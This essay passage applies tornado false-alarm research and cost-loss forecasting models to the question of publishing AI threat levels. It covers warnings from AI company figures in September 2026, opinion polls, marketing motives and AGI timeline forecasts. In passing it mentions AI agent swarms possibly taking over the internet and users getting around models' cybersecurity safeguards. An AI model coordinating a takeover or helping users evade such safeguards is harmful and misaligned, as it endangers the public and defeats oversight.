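About 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which gives researchers ample data to test for a "cry wolf" effect. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, with other factors held constant. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80 percent of warnings were false, and a local forecaster quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* had "no doubt" that the false alarms caused deaths in 2011. Forecasters can reduce false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but then they miss more tornadoes.

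Casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents and found that a county's actual false alarm rate predicted how they responded to tornado warnings, but didn't predict how high they thought the rate was. Residents also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. For example, some people may see a tornado that hits the next town as a near miss rather than a false alarm.

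*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports more reassuring results from four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false alarm rate nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether respondents took shelter, and respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. But these are self-reports, so they don't outweigh the casualty figures.

In an experiment published in 2015, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn gave groups of participants computer advice with different rates of false alarms. The participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads. Very high rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

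False alarms seem to reduce trust when most warnings are false, but small changes in the false-alarm rate may not matter much. A publisher of AI threat levels would probably gain more trust by printing probabilities than by trying to remove a few false alarms. Tornado warnings are only a loose comparison, however, because residents can see within an hour whether a tornado has come. With AI, the public may never find out whether a warning was false or the precautions worked.

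Roulston and Smith used a mathematical model to work out how much forecasters should adjust their warnings for people who stop listening after false alarms. In one case, protection costs 1 percent of the loss and people are fairly tolerant of false alarms. If forecasters warn whenever the probability is above 1 percent, about 40 percent of people respond. If they wait for 30 percent, 79 percent respond, and the average total cost falls by about half. But that result assumes high probabilities are common. When they are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5 percent. AI catastrophes are closer to the second case, so waiting for near-certainty would gain little. Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability itself, so that an electricity company and a householder can each decide when to act based on their own costs.

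### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026) within the next ten years. According to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but was worried about future ones.

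Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He asked for outside scrutiny, common safety standards among democracies and negotiations with China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

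These warnings are hard to compare because they have no common scale. Hubinger gave a severity, a likelihood and a period. Amodei described an ability and said when it might arrive, but not how probable it was. ABC News reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI could go "very badly", which doesn't specify a severity, likelihood, period or ability. Even Hubinger's figure doesn't translate into a single threat level. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year if it is spread evenly, but if the risk is low today, most of it must come later.

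President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the United States had to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told companies they didn't need permission to slow down. Congress had no firm plans, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political inaction in Washington. Later that month six companies signed the voluntary White House accord on audits, but by early December Congress had passed none of the bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. It is unclear how much the warnings contributed to the accord or the bills.

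In June, the same administration had quickly banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. That concern was about a specific weakness in particular models, and the government could use existing export controls. This shows that a government hostile to a general alarm may still respond to a narrow one, though one comparison can't prove that specific warnings work better.

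The public was much more worried than the president. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Another poll, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that in October, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

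These polls don't show that the warnings changed people's minds. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The warnings could still have raised fears of extinction, which that question didn't measure.

### Marketing, rivals and markets

Unlike a tornado warning, a warning about AI may attract customers and investors to the thing it warns about. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful the technology is. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised a TechCrunch discussion in which one editor suggested that investors might read danger as a sign of technical leadership. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the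 Plug, complains that journalists repeat round numbers such as 10 percent without asking for evidence, until people no longer know what to believe.

Marketing doesn't explain everything that happened in September. Coxon gave up his job, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it isn't evidence that he is right. Another TechCrunch editor noted that the summer's break-ins made the companies look as if they didn't fully control their models, which is bad publicity. But the suspicion that warnings are marketing matters even if it is unfair, because 74 percent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An independent institute would have no product to sell, and it could grade the danger ("cyberattacks: level 3") instead of the model, so that no company could advertise the only level 4 product.

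Warnings can also encourage rivals to race. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American bomb programme. Trump responded similarly to the AI warnings, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." A public threat level would probably add little to this, because AI companies were already racing and learn more from one another's products than from a threat level. But nobody has measured the effect well, so a publisher should at least leave out technical details that would help a competitor or a criminal.

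A higher threat level could raise AI companies' share prices if investors take it as a sign of more capable models, or lower them if investors expect regulation. A clearer problem is that testers, officials and company staff would know about a change before everyone else and could trade on it. Statistics agencies limit this by publishing at fixed times and restricting early access. An AI institute could do the same for routine reviews, though it couldn't hold back an urgent warning until the markets closed.

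Alarm about extinction may also distract people from other dangers. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) thinks this alarm hides economic and social disruption. The polls suggest the public can worry about more than one danger. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

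### The case against silence

Governments need time to prepare because, as Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, they move slowly. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. A legislature that starts work only when the danger is obvious could easily take longer than that to pass a law and set up a regulator. If Yudkowsky is right that every sign of danger will be open to dispute, people who wait for an indisputable one will never raise the alarm.

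Silence also does little to slow the race. Companies can usually guess what their competitors are building, so those left uninformed are mostly the public, the hospitals and the electricity companies that would have to cope with an attack. If they later learned that a developer had known about the danger, they would have good reason to distrust its next reassurance.

The strength of the evidence still matters. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the most vocal people in 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that this made a backlash inevitable. By September he could point to real break-ins. The president still called the danger a hoax, but people who were willing to listen had evidence they could check.

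### The date with a 10 percent chance

Forecasters usually report a median, the date by which they think an event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for artificial general intelligence (AGI) the headline should be the date by which the chance reaches 10 percent, because the whole world is at stake. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it says that if astronomers saw a 10 percent chance that aliens would land this year, people would not plan around the median. The post puts the 10 percent date in 2026 and calls for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI.

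The cost-loss rule can justify preparing for a date earlier than the median forecast. Suppose forecasters give dangerous AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2036, and preparations take three years. A government that aims to be ready by the median date can wait until the end of 2033 to start, but has an even chance of being too late. If it aims for the 10 percent date, it has to start by the end of 2026 and has a one-in-ten chance of being too late. The right date depends on the precaution's cost relative to the loss it prevents. A precaution that costs 1 percent of that loss should be ready by the 1 percent date, while one that costs 30 percent can wait until the 30 percent date.

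The post's date for AGI has much weaker support. It is an average of several forecasts, and one critic noted that some of them define AGI by tests such as a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A system could pass those without being dangerous. According to the post's reply, a single system would have to pass all the tests, and such a system could also automate AI research. The critic answered that developers could train one model on all four tasks without making it good at anything else. Another critic put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 far below 1 in 10,000.

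AGI could arrive without causing a catastrophe, so a forecast of when it will arrive is not a forecast of disaster. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI this year and a 10 percent chance that it then leads to disaster, the chance of disaster from AGI built this year is 1 percent. That is enough to justify precautions that impose little burden, but it is a weaker argument for a worldwide ban than a 10 percent chance of disaster would be.

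Early dates also look wrong most of the time, even when the forecast is sound. If the chance of the event were 10 percent every year, five years would still pass without it 59 percent of the time, and by then many people would have stopped listening. Planners should first see the date by which the chance reaches 10 percent, because it affects when they have to start. The public also needs the 50 percent date and a definition of the event. A notice could read: "AI that can shut down a regional electricity network without human help: 10 percent chance by 2029, 50 percent by 2036."
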